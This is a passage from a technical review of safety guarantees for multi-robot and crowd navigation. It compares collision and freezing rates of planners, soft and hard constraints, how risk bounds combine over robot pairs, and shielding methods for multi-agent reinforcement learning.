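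Trautman tested the planners over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At densities close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution didn't make it safer, because evasive manoeuvres in a crowd can be dangerous. One robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. In this case, the remedy was to model the crowd better, which didn't require accepting more risk.

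### Speed and collisions in current planners

Researchers now routinely measure freezing as well as collisions. *TASC* (2026) describes the share of runs that reach the time limit as the standard proxy for freezing. *HiCrowd* (2026) also counts the time steps when the robot stands still, and *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) counts those when its speed is below a low threshold.

A low collision rate can be misleading without a measure of how often the robot reaches its goal. In the tests of *DUGM-R* (2026), an MPPI planner had the fewest collisions but ran out of time in 61.1% of runs and reached the goal in only 35.6%, which leaves about 3% for collisions. The paper's new method reached the goal in 76.7% of runs and collided in 13.3%. It had about one collision for every six successful trips, compared with one for every eleven with the MPPI planner. An operator who can send help to a stuck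 robot may well prefer the MPPI planner.

Trevisan and colleagues simulated a robot in a 6 m wide corridor. The table gives their results with 12 pedestrians, averaged over 100 runs. The third column is the highest collision probability at any time in a run, which they calculated afterwards:

| Planner | Time to finish (s) | Highest collision probability | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI that ignores uncertainty | 19.0 | not reported | 43% |
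| MPPI with a risk limit | 19.9 | 4.0% | 98% |
| Scenario-based predictive control | 21.3 | 5.1% | 96% |
| Frenét planner | 22.3 | 21.6% | 74% |

Adding a risk estimate and a 5% limit to MPPI lengthened travel time by 0.9 seconds, or under 5%, and more than doubled the success rate. With four pedestrians, it added 0.3 seconds and raised the success rate from 86% to 100%.

The scenario-based planner was slower, although its permitted risk was also 5%. Its limit is stricter because it applies to the whole planned path rather than to each time step, but Trevisan and colleagues attribute the delay to how closely the planner follows the reference path. This leads it into risky positions, where it often finds no permitted plan and has to brake. Their own planner penalises risk even below the limit and tends to avoid such positions. The difference in success rates, 98% against 96%, is too small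 to mean much with 100 runs each.

None of these planners uses a worst-case method, so the experiment doesn't measure the excessive caution that Trevisan and colleagues attribute to such methods. To measure it directly, an experiment would keep the planner and the crowd the same and vary only the permitted risk.

Shields can also keep agents from completing their tasks. Zhang and colleagues simulated a shield that uses braking as the backup. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned controller alone kept robots safe less than half the time. The shield kept every robot safe in all 500 runs, but the robots reached their goals less often. This comparison overstates how much the shield hinders the robots, because an unshielded robot that collided on the way could still count as reaching its goal. Dividing a shield among several agents can block more actions, since each agent then has to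 allow for what the others might do.

### When no control satisfies the constraint

A strict constraint can also leave the optimiser with no feasible solution, as happened in the corridor simulations of Mestres and colleagues when the noise grew. The robot still has to do something, so its safety then depends on the fallback its designer has provided.

A common answer is a soft constraint, which lets the optimiser break the limit by an amount s, called the slack, at a price of ρ per unit. Suppose the robots would like to aim for a gap of 1.2 m but the constraint requires a target of at least 1.43 m. The optimiser then minimises

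(target − 1.2)² + ρs, where s is the shortfall below 1.43 m

Just below 1.43 m, raising the target increases the first term at a rate of 2 × 0.23, or 0.46, per metre. If ρ is above 0.46, falling short of the limit would add more to the penalty than it takes off the first term, so the robots aim for exactly 1.43 m. If ρ were 0.3, they would aim for 1.35 m. A penalty on the square of the shortfall would always leave the target slightly short, however large its weight.

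With a high enough ρ, the soft constraint therefore gives the same answer as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. At a gap of 0.9 m, the hard constraint has no solution because the limited-control robots cannot reach 1.43 m, so it returns no control. With the soft constraint, they aim for 1.40 m, which is the best they can do.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) compared the two versions on three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. The agents learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that trains several controllers together. A safety layer used small neural networks to predict how each action would change the distances between agents, and replaced the proposed actions with the closest ones that satisfied the constraints. In the soft version, ρ was 1,000.

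In ordinary conditions, neither version had any collisions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder, either by adding a random disturbance after each step or by letting the agents start in unsafe positions. The table gives averages over ten training runs of 8,000 episodes each, followed by tests of 100 episodes:

| Condition and constraint | Reward in training | Collisions in training | Collisions in tests |
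|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances, none | −92 | 194,844 | 1,500 |
| Disturbances, hard | −90 | 112,190 | 678 |
| Disturbances, soft | −87 | 3,899 | 41 |
| Unsafe starts, none | −94 | 174,267 | 1,387 |
| Unsafe starts, hard | −84 | 27,210 | 137 |
| Unsafe starts, soft | −136 | 3,977 | 53 |

With disturbances, the hard constraint prevented 42% of collisions and the soft one 98%. The hard version did worse because it could not correct the agents' actions when its optimisation had no solution. This happened in 57% of episodes with disturbances and 21% of those with unsafe starts. In those cases, the soft version still steered the agents apart as well as it could. A hard constraint with a backup controller might have done as well, but the experiment did not include one.

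Softening the constraint is sensible when the strict version cannot be met. But the soft version does not guarantee zero violations, as Sheebaelhamd and colleagues acknowledge, and thousands of collisions still occurred during training with it.

### What the controller never tries

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues conclude that the safety layer doesn't stop the agents from learning their task. With disturbances, all three versions earned nearly the same reward, which supports this conclusion. But with unsafe starts, the soft version earned well below the unconstrained agents, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The reward includes a penalty for collisions, so the soft version's agents must have lost even more on the task itself.

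The experiment is also a weak test of how much the safety layer limits exploration, because the training program adds random exploration noise to each action after the layer has corrected it. The agents could therefore still try actions that the layer had not checked.

Koenighofer and colleagues' drone experiments provide more direct evidence because they compared shields with different risk limits on the same task. The drone learned more slowly and earned less reward with the zero-risk shield than with shields that allowed a small risk.

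### When strictness is worth its price

Some constraints already allow for failures, such as a chance constraint with a 1% limit, so enforcing that limit every time is not excessive. Treating the limit as a penalty relaxes the constraint further, because the planner can then exceed 1% when the gain outweighs the penalty.

The safe set may also include a buffer. Suppose the operator chose a minimum gap of 1 m for comfort, although 0.8 m would be safe. Robots that enforce 0.8 m against every disturbance of up to 0.6 m can aim for a gap of 1.40 m. Robots that enforce 1 m with a 1% risk over 1,000 steps must aim for 1.43 m. The stricter method lets the robots drive closer together here because it enforces the safety limit without the comfort buffer.

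Some violations are also more harmful than others, so a designer can be strict about some and lenient about others. For the two robots, a collision is worse than a loss of contact. If there is no limit on how far they can move, fully protecting both edges against noise of up to 0.6 m restricts their target distance to between 1.6 and 2.4 m. Allowing a 1% risk per step at the upper edge, where they lose contact, extends this range to 2.77 m without weakening the protection against collisions.

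Better equipment or a better model can recover lost performance without adding risk. For the two robots, an extra 10 cm of control per step expanded the set from empty to the whole interval. A stronger backup controller had the same effect on their shield. In *DUGM-R*, adding a recovery manoeuvre that the robot starts when risk is high cut collisions from 25.6% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 68.9% to 76.7%, although timeouts increased from about 5% to 10%.

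*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tests a worst-case safety filter that steers a robot away from positions where an oncoming pedestrian could force a collision. The robot cannot stop and can turn only at a limited rate. In simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians who made no effort to avoid it, the robot succeeded in about 95%, 92% and 82% of scenarios, with 100 scenarios per crowd size. The filter outperformed four predictive planners at every density with similar path lengths and travel times, so its advantage did not come from detours or excessive caution. But its neural network only approximates the worst case, and the robot still failed in about 18% of the densest scenarios.

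*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a planner that continually adjusts its estimate of the uncertainty in pedestrians' movements. Its collision rate was 2.24%, compared with 2.72% for an earlier learned planner, and its average travel time was 17.0 seconds, compared with 17.5. The planners may differ in other ways, but the result shows that fewer collisions need not mean slower travel.

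## How guarantees combine across many agents

If each pair of robots in a warehouse is guaranteed to keep a safe distance with at least 99% probability, the probability that all pairs do so may be below 99%, because each pair adds its own risk of a violation. Whether a robot's move is safe also depends on what the others do in the same step.

### Risk grows with the number of pairs

Twenty robots form 190 pairs. Suppose noise disturbs the distance between the robots in each pair as it does in the two-robot example, and each pair keeps the 0.43 m margin that limits its risk to 1% over 1,000 steps. If the pairs fail independently, the robots in at least one pair come too close in 85% of runs.

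The union bound works for pairs as it does for steps. To hold the whole team's risk to 1%, the designer can give each pair 1/190 of it, or about 5 in 100 million per step. That requires a margin of 5.3 standard deviations, or 0.53 m. The table shows the margin for other team sizes:

| Robots | Pairs | Permitted risk per pair and step | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.43 |
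| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 4.5 million | 0.50 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in 19 million | 0.53 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 495 million | 0.59 |

Going from two robots to twenty multiplies the number of pairs by 190 but adds only ten centimetres to the margin, because the Gaussian distribution has a thin tail. A designer who knew only the mean and standard deviation of the noise would have to use Cantelli's inequality, which gives a margin of 32 m for two robots and 436 m for twenty.

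A guarantee that holds for every disturbance does not weaken as the team grows, because each pair's probability of failure is zero and so is the sum. If the noise never exceeds 0.6 m, the worst-case margin is 0.60 m for any number of robots. Accepting a 1% risk reduces this margin by 17 cm with two robots, 7 cm with twenty, and almost nothing with a hundred.

Unbounded noise eventually pushes every gap between agents out of its safe set, and having more pairs also makes the first exit come sooner. A single gap stays inside a corridor 1.2 m wide for 19 months on average. With 190 independent gaps of this kind, the first exit comes after about three days on average.

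### When the sum overstates the risk

The union bound holds no matter how the pairs' violations depend on each other. It is almost exact if violations are rare and seldom coincide, but too high if one mishap causes several violations. For example, a robot that skids into a row of five parked robots causes one accident, but the sum counts it five times.

The layout of the robots can make many pairs irrelevant. Twenty robots in single file also form 190 pairs, but a robot cannot come too close to the robot two places away without first coming too close to its neighbour. The designer therefore only has to cover the 19 gaps between neighbours, and the margin falls to 0.49 m. On an open floor, each robot might have at most six others within reach at any step. That leaves 60 pairs to share the budget for the step, and the margin is 0.51 m.

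The team's risk is at least that of its riskiest pair, so a pair that drives close together throughout the run needs at least 0.43 m. Knowing exactly how the violations overlap could therefore save at most 10 cm for the twenty robots.

### Measuring danger in seconds

A fast vehicle far away can be more dangerous than a stationary one nearby. Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, therefore measure danger by time. For each pair of agents, τ is the time until they would collide under specified controllers if there were no noise. The designer also chooses a critical time τc, for instance the time an emergency stop takes. The pair's barrier certificate is

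B = exp(τc − τ)

B equals 1 when the time to collision equals the critical time τc, and approaches zero as the time to collision increases. If τc is 5 seconds, B is 0.007 when the agents are 10 seconds from a collision.

The controller must keep the average rate of change of B at or below −αB + β, where α and β are non-negative constants. With α = 0, this gives the bound γ + βT on the risk of one pair, where γ is the largest starting value of B and T the length of the run. If α is positive and at least as large as β, the bound improves to

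ρ = 1 − (1 − γ) exp(−βT)

Barthel Sorensen and colleagues then add up the risk bounds for all pairs. If every pair has the same bound ρ, the risk for N agents is at most N(N − 1)/2 times ρ. Since ρ can't be lower than γ, the sum also determines how far apart in time the agents must start. To certify a risk of at most 1%, a single pair has to start at least 4.6 seconds above the critical time. With twenty agents and that risk split equally among the pairs, every pair has to start at least 9.9 seconds above it.

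A backup controller can lower the bound on the team's risk. In a corollary, two agents switch to their backups when only τc remains before a collision, and switch back once they are at least 2τc from any collision. If the backups succeed with probability p, the bound is multiplied by 1 − p. Backups that work 99% of the time would therefore cut a bound of 1.9% to 0.019%.

This result assumes that the backups restore the safety margin with probability p, and that they don't break the barrier condition for any other pair, whatever the other agents do. The second assumption is hard to meet in a crowd, where swerving away from one robot often means swerving towards another.

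The proof also omits the case where a pair uses its backup more than once in a run, which gives the backup several chances to fail. If another emergency follows a recovery with probability at most q, dividing the bound by 1 − q is enough to correct for this, and the change is small when q is small.

### Trials of the time-to-collision barrier

In their tests, Barthel Sorensen and colleagues assume that the other agent steers towards a collision as hard as it can while the first does nothing. They use a neural network to estimate the time to collision, because simulating every pursuit would be too slow. The theorem covers only the exact time, and overestimating it by half a second makes B 39% too small.

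The first test had two agents on crossing paths. One moved at constant speed, and the other, which noise disturbed, could only speed up or slow down. The parameters gave every method the same guarantee, a collision risk below 25%. Each controlled 1,000 runs:

| Barrier | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Collision cone | 97.6% | 6.0% |
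| Velocity obstacle | 78.3% | 4.3% |
| Future-focused | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The collision-cone barrier led to fewer collisions than the time-to-collision barrier, but the agent almost never reached the crossing point. With the future-focused barrier, collisions occurred in 37.6% of runs, well above its bound. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues infer that the controller using this barrier could not always meet the barrier condition. The experiment had only one pair of agents, so it does not test the sum over pairs.

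In the second test, five pursuers chased one slower aircraft. The aircraft suffered 3.7 collisions per 100 seconds with the time-to-collision barrier and 16.2 with a barrier based on distance. With the time-to-collision barrier, half of the close encounters ended in a collision, compared with 69% with the distance barrier. The barrier condition failed almost all the time, so the guarantee did not apply, but the result shows that the time-to-collision barrier can still guide evasive manoeuvres well.

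### When the pairs' demands conflict

The sum over pairs assumes that a single joint control satisfies every pair's condition at every moment. Suppose a robot drives between two others that are 2.9 m apart and do not react to it. It must stay at least 1 m from each. With a margin of 0.43 m on each side, it needs 2.86 m, which just fits. With the 0.53 m margin for a team of twenty, it needs 3.06 m, so it can satisfy either constraint alone but not both.

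Dividing the risk budget unequally can resolve this conflict. If the robot aims for the middle, it is 1.45 m from each neighbour and has a margin of 0.45 m. The combined risk for the two gaps is then about 0.68% over 1,000 steps, which leaves 0.32% of the team's 1% for the other 188 pairs. Those pairs then need a margin of 0.55 m instead of 0.53 m, which is possible only if they have the space.

If the neighbours were only 1.9 m apart, no division of risk would help, and at least one would have to move. So the controllers must coordinate, or the designer must decide in advance which agent gives way.

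### Safe moves that depend on each other

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates a related problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at a narrow door, where 1 means enter and 0 means wait.

A central shield with access to both agents' choices permits (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). If each agent instead has its own mask, a list of the actions it may take, designed without assumptions about the other agent, the mask can include only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does. Action 1 is unsafe when both agents choose it, so both masks exclude it. This leaves only (0,0), and neither robot ever goes through the door.

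The same thing happens with continuous moves. Suppose each of the two robots can change the gap between them by up to 0.5 m in either direction, and noise then changes it by up to another 0.6 m. At a gap of 2 m, their combined move must change the gap by at most 0.4 m. A robot that assumes nothing about the other has no safe move, because even if it stands still, the other might change the gap by 0.5 m.

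If each robot may change the gap by at most 0.2 m, both can choose any move within that limit without communicating. The limits could instead be 0.4 m for one robot and zero for the other. Any such split rules out some safe combinations of moves. Equal limits, for example, forbid one robot from moving 0.4 m even when the other stands still.

### From one shield to many

The first multi-agent shields for reinforcement learning checked the joint action directly. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a centralized version, in which one program receives every agent's proposed action. If the combination is unsafe, the program replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. The agents whose actions it changed receive a penalty, so they can learn to avoid unsafe combinations.

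Computing a central shield requires solving a safety game over all agents' positions in advance, and the size of this game grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their alternative divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own factored shield, which monitors only the agents currently inside. An agent can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the one it is joining allow the move. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

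On four maps with two agents, neither kind of shield let any collisions happen. The table gives the average number of steps the agents took to reach their targets after training:

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Shielded agents were often faster than unshielded ones, so safety did not always reduce performance. Agents with factored shields were slower than those with the central shield on every map, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute to waiting at the borders. In two tasks with four simulated particles, factored shields also prevented collisions during 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, the particles collided 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other.

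Both versions need communication while the agents are moving. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove this need by splitting a finished central shield into separate masks. For each state, their algorithm

1. picks one safe joint action,
2. proposes one more action for one agent,
3. keeps it only if every combination it creates is safe, and
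4. repeats this for the remaining actions and agents.

In the door example, the algorithm might start with only the pair (0,0). Giving the first robot action 1 adds only the safe pair (1,0), so the algorithm accepts it. Giving the second robot action 1 as well would allow the unsafe pair (1,1), so the algorithm rejects it. The first robot has the right of way, and the team can use two of the three safe pairs instead of one. If the algorithm considered the second robot first, that robot would get the right of way instead.

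Each agent must also be able to track the shield's state without knowing what the others chose. The algorithm rejects actions that would make this impossible and requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions.

In the grid tests of Melcer and colleagues, two agents with five moves each had 25 possible joint actions. Averaged over all shield states, the central shield permitted 23.30 of these and the separate masks permitted 22.07. This loss is small, but the masks are stricter when the agents are close together. There were no violations with either method, and the agents earned similar rewards with both on most maps.

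The main obstacle remains, because the algorithm needs a central shield to be computed first. For two agents on a grid, that shield had 71,130 states before simplification. The shield also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several models with subtle but serious bugs before arriving at correct ones.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders cause unnecessary stops. Suppose one robot is due to enter a cell that another is about to leave for the next block. The first robot's shield has no information about whether the next block will admit the second robot, so it makes the first robot wait.

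*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and when they separate, it splits again. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield with the usual computational load.

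When the equations of motion were known, agents with dynamic shields had no collisions in tests with groups of 4, 8 and 12. With 12 agents, a learning algorithm that only penalised collisions averaged 38 collisions in one task and 44 in another. A method based on barrier functions also avoided all collisions, but earned slightly less reward than dynamic shields with 12 agents.

The short horizon weakens the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues argue that recomputing the shield keeps the agents safe at every step, but this assumes that each new k-step game has a solution, and it may not. In the gap example, suppose noise can reach 0.6 m and the robots can correct only 0.5 m. They can then guarantee three safe steps from a gap of 2.7 m. After one step the gap may be 2.8 m, from which they can guarantee only two, so a new three-step shield would have no permitted move.

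Xiao and colleagues also tested shields that used a model of the motion learned from data. They report a safety rate above 90% with up to eight agents. Their printed formula counts the steps with a collision, but the figure makes sense only as the share of steps without one, so up to one step in ten could have involved a collision. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model can undermine the guarantee.

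### Promises in a fixed order

Drivers assume that the car behind will not ram them, so they do not work out what every other car might do. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) turns this assumption into a proof rule.

The main example is a line of ten cars, nine of which the method controls. Each of these must keep the distance to the car ahead above zero and below 200 m. Only the last car in the line can guarantee this alone, because any other car could be hit from behind and brought to a halt while the car ahead drove away.

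The method starts with the last car. Nothing is behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without assuming anything, that it will not hit the car ahead. The shield of the car ahead relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line. Because each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, the argument is not circular. The cars do not need to communicate on the road, since the guarantees are already part of their shields.

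Each car's shield uses only three variables: the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. At the full 200 m, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

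The score in this test was the sum of the distances between cars, and lower was better. The shielded cars scored 26,435. The best unshielded controller scored 16,854, which is 36% lower, but it followed so closely that it risked a crash.

In a second test, ten chemical production units passed material to one another and had to keep their tanks from overflowing. Two units supplied customers and were not allowed to run dry. They could not guarantee this unless their suppliers had material, so Brorholt and colleagues required every unit to guarantee that its tank would never be empty. Despite this stricter requirement, the shielded units achieved a lower cost than the best unshielded ones (172 against 291), probably because the shields also made the learning problem smaller.

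The designer still has to find suitable promises and an order in which they can support one another. The method also works on a finite grid of states.

### Promises that support each other

Sometimes no order works, because each agent needs a promise from the other. Adalat and colleagues handle such cases with contracts, which contain one promise per agent and together imply that the whole system is safe. At the door, the second robot could promise always to wait, which allows the first to enter. (An ordered proof could handle this case too, since the second robot can keep its promise without help.)

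If two promises depend on each other, a proof might use each to justify the other even though neither agent can keep its promise. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract at once. Their algorithm shrinks a set of states like the iteration for invariant sets, but it keeps a state only if there is a mask for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions leads back into the set for every possible outcome. If the starting state remains in the final set, all the promises hold at the start and every permitted step preserves them.

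In one benchmark, two agents must stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. The holders might walk away, so a cautious mask keeps the runner out of both doorways unless a contract obliges the holders to stay.

A program certifies a collection of contracts before training. In the largest cases, it examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. During training, a second program tries the certified contracts in turn and increasingly uses those that have recently produced the highest team reward. It switches only between episodes, so a single certified contract applies throughout each episode. A stricter contract can lead to a higher team reward than a permissive one if it makes cooperation easier to learn.

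In three of the six benchmarks, no set of separate masks could satisfy the safety rule without contracts. In the other three, contracts raised the reward towards that of agents with a central shield and a central controller. Agents can achieve the best safe behaviour only if the collection includes a contract that permits it. Adalat and colleagues limit the complexity of the promises to keep the search manageable, so some useful contracts may be missing.

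### Switching only some agents to the backup

MAMPS, the braking shield described earlier, switches only some agents to the backup, because stopping the entire fleet when two robots are on a collision course would be wasteful. According to Brorholt and colleagues, it uses a greedy algorithm to find a small enough group.

Suppose two of twenty robots are approaching each other at one end of a hall. MAMPS could brake one or both and let the other eighteen continue. It must still check that the resulting joint state is recoverable, since a robot that brakes suddenly may become an obstacle for the robot behind it.

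Brorholt and colleagues object that the shield is centralized, which limits how far it can scale. The shield also relies on noise-free motion. With noise, each robot near the limit of what its backup can handle adds another chance of failure, so the designer has to divide the permitted risk among those robots.

### Why finite models do not carry over to Gaussian noise

The game-based shields of ElSayed-Aly, Melcer, Brorholt, Adalat and their colleagues account for every next state that has a non-zero probability, however unlikely, so the guarantee covers every path that could occur. In a finite model, each step may have only a few possible outcomes.

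With Gaussian noise, any move can produce any gap between the two robots, including an unsafe one. When they aim for the middle of their interval, the chance of leaving it is only 1.5 in 10^23, but a shield of this kind would still forbid the move because the chance is above zero. It would forbid every other move for the same reason, so the first pass of the shrinking iteration would discard the whole interval.

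Treating the noise as bounded gives a usable guarantee. Suppose a shield keeps twenty robots safe as long as no disturbance to any of their 190 pairwise distances exceeds 0.6 m, and Gaussian noise exceeds this limit with probability 2 in a billion per distance per step. By the union bound, the chance of any larger disturbance within 1,000 steps is below 0.04%, so the robots stay safe for all 1,000 steps with probability at least 99.96%.

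The shield must then also be valid for continuous positions, so each grid cell has to represent every position inside it, and the possible next cells must include every cell the robots could reach from any of those positions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead restricted their simulated particles to positions with a precision of 0.1, so their guarantee covers only the restricted system.

A grid over twenty robots' joint states would be far too large, but ordered promises could reduce it to a few variables per robot. Methods based on promises do not yet cover continuous systems, which Brorholt and colleagues leave to future work, or probabilistic promises, which Adalat and colleagues also leave to future work.

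### Methods that cover continuous states, noise and several agents

| Method | Continuous states | Random motion | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | No, only a grid | Finitely many outcomes | Two with a central shield, four with factored shields |
| Separate masks of Melcer and colleagues | No | Finitely many outcomes | Two in tests |
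| Dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues | Through a finite abstraction | No guarantee if the model is wrong | Up to 12 in tests |
| Ordered promises of Brorholt and colleagues | No, only a grid | Finitely many outcomes | Nine cars or ten production units |
| Contracts of Adalat and colleagues | No | Finitely many outcomes | Yes |
| MAMPS | Yes | No | Yes, with central control |
| Gaussian-process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli | Yes | Yes, with bounded disturbances | One agent |
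| Planner of Dergachev and Yakovlev | Yes | Yes, Gaussian | Yes, with a limit per pair and step |
| Time-to-collision barrier of Barthel Sorensen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, Brownian motion | Yes, if one control satisfies every pair |
| Weighted pairwise barriers of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, judged from sampled runs |

Only the last three rows cover all three features. Dergachev and Yakovlev's planner does not limit the risk for the whole team or over the whole run. The time-to-collision barrier limits both, but its theorem assumes that the conflicts between pairs that make crowded spaces difficult do not occur.

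The weighted pairwise barriers come from *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using $\psi$-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees*. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees put an upper bound on the risk with a stated confidence, like the earlier sample-based guarantees. In the simplest form, the designer simulates the whole team many times and counts the runs with any violation. If 459 independent runs are all safe, the designer can be 99% confident that the risk per run is at most 1%.

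Testing the team as a whole avoids both problems with pairs. The designer does not have to add up 190 risks, and violations caused by conflicting constraints show up in the runs. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of robots, although larger teams take longer to simulate. However, showing that the risk is below one in a million would require about 4.6 million safe runs. The result also applies only to the controller, team size and starting positions that the designer simulated, so an operator who adds a twenty-first robot has to repeat the test.

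## What happens when the noise model is wrong

A stated probability is only as accurate as the noise distribution used to compute it. Most of the margins for the two robots are based on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Under that noise, a margin of 0.43 m limits the risk to 1% over 1,000 steps. If the true standard deviation is 0.12 m, the same margin leaves a risk of 16%.

Errors in the assumed shape of the noise distribution are harder to notice. Suppose a wheel slips in one step out of 1,000, and the noise in that step has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The overall standard deviation is still 0.101 m, and nearly half the slips shift the gap by less than 0.3 m, so they look like ordinary noise. Yet the risk over 1,000 steps rises from 1% to about 18%.

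### Knowing only the mean and the variance

A cautious designer could assume nothing about the shape. Cantelli's inequality, which Mestres and colleagues use in one of their barrier conditions, holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation s. It gives a margin of

s√((1 − δ)/δ)

where δ is the per-step risk. The middle row of the table uses a sharper inequality for distributions with a single peak:

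| What the designer knows | Margin for a 1% risk per step (m) | Margin for a 0.001% risk per step (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The noise is Gaussian | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Mean, standard deviation, and that there is one peak | 0.66 | 21 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1.0 | 31.6 |

The last margin is so large because at least one distribution with the same mean and variance requires it. If the noise shortened the gap by 31.6 m once in 100,000 steps and lengthened it by 0.3 mm in every other step, its mean would be zero and its standard deviation 0.1 m. A warehouse robot cannot move that far in a tenth of a second, but the mean and variance alone do not rule it out.

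Even the middle of the robots' interval is only 1 m from either edge. Without knowing the shape of the noise distribution, the designer can't certify a per-step risk below 1% there. Under the Gaussian model, the same risk is 1.5 in 10^23.

### Checking the risk by testing

The designer could instead test the robots until the evidence supports the claimed risk. The formula for shields that check an action by random simulation applies here too. For 95% confidence that the per-step risk is at most 0.00001, the number n of independent trials without a failure must satisfy

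n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.00001), or 299,572 trials

At ten steps a second, 300,000 steps take a little over eight hours, which is feasible for two robots. Testing for a risk of one in a billion would take more than nine years.

The robots also have to be much safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing. They have only a 5% chance if their true risk is exactly 0.00001, and a 74% chance if it is ten times lower. A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 474,000.

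The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they take place under the conditions in which the robots will work. If gusts last ten steps each, 300,000 steps contain only 30,000 gusts. Eight hours of testing on a dry floor also provide no evidence about a wet one.

### Designing from samples

The scenario approach uses the same calculation to choose the margin. The designer records N disturbances and sets the margin to the largest recorded shift towards the other robot, which is the smallest margin that would have been safe against all of them. The risk exceeds δ only if none of the N samples came from the worst fraction δ of disturbances, which has probability at most (1 − δ)^N. So 299,572 samples again give 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.00001.

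If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of that many shifts is typically about 0.46 m. Using data instead of the Gaussian assumption therefore adds 3 cm to the robots' margin and takes a day of recording. Cantelli's inequality adds 31 m because it uses only the mean and variance, which lack the direct information about the tail that the samples contain.

A controller with more adjustable quantities needs more samples, because it can fit the recorded disturbances more closely. With two adjustable quantities, the number of samples needed rises to about 474,000.

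Concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which bound the error of a sample average, suit rare events less well. Estimating a failure rate to within 0.00001 at 95% confidence takes about 18 billion samples with Hoeffding's inequality. In the corridor simulation of Mestres and colleagues, where the permitted risk was 10% per step, the Hoeffding condition used 3,252 samples and the scenario condition 113. (The exact scenario formula would have required only 44.)

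With either method, 95% confidence means that up to one data set in twenty produces a controller that exceeds its risk limit, and the designer cannot tell from the data when this has happened. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many scenario samples.

### Covering every distribution near the data

A distributionally robust constraint must hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which the designer makes large enough that it probably contains the true one. Cantelli's inequality gives the margin needed when the set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, and a smaller set allows a smaller margin.

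One common set contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of an estimate. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the robots must satisfy a CVaR limit at the 1% level, and the set allows a distance of 1 mm. In the worst case, all the movement falls on the worst 1% of outcomes and shifts each by 10 cm, so the margin grows from 0.27 m to 0.37 m. At the 0.001% level, the same 1 mm could shift the worst outcomes by 100 m. The method is therefore practical for moderate risk levels but becomes very cautious when the level is tiny.

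Ning, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, apply the idea to robots among randomly moving obstacles. Obstacles often block a robot's view, so the robots pool what they have seen:

1. A robot that sees an obstacle move asks the others how much data they have on it, and adopts the summary that rests on the most data.
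2. It adds its own observation and sorts the obstacle's movements into modes, such as going straight or turning.
3. It builds an ambiguity set that allows for errors in each mode's frequency, mean and covariance.
4. It extends this set over the planning horizon and merges similar modes to save computing time. The merged set contains the original one, so merging does not weaken the guarantee.
5. It places a plane between itself and the obstacle that satisfies a CVaR limit for every distribution in the set, and plans a path on its own side.

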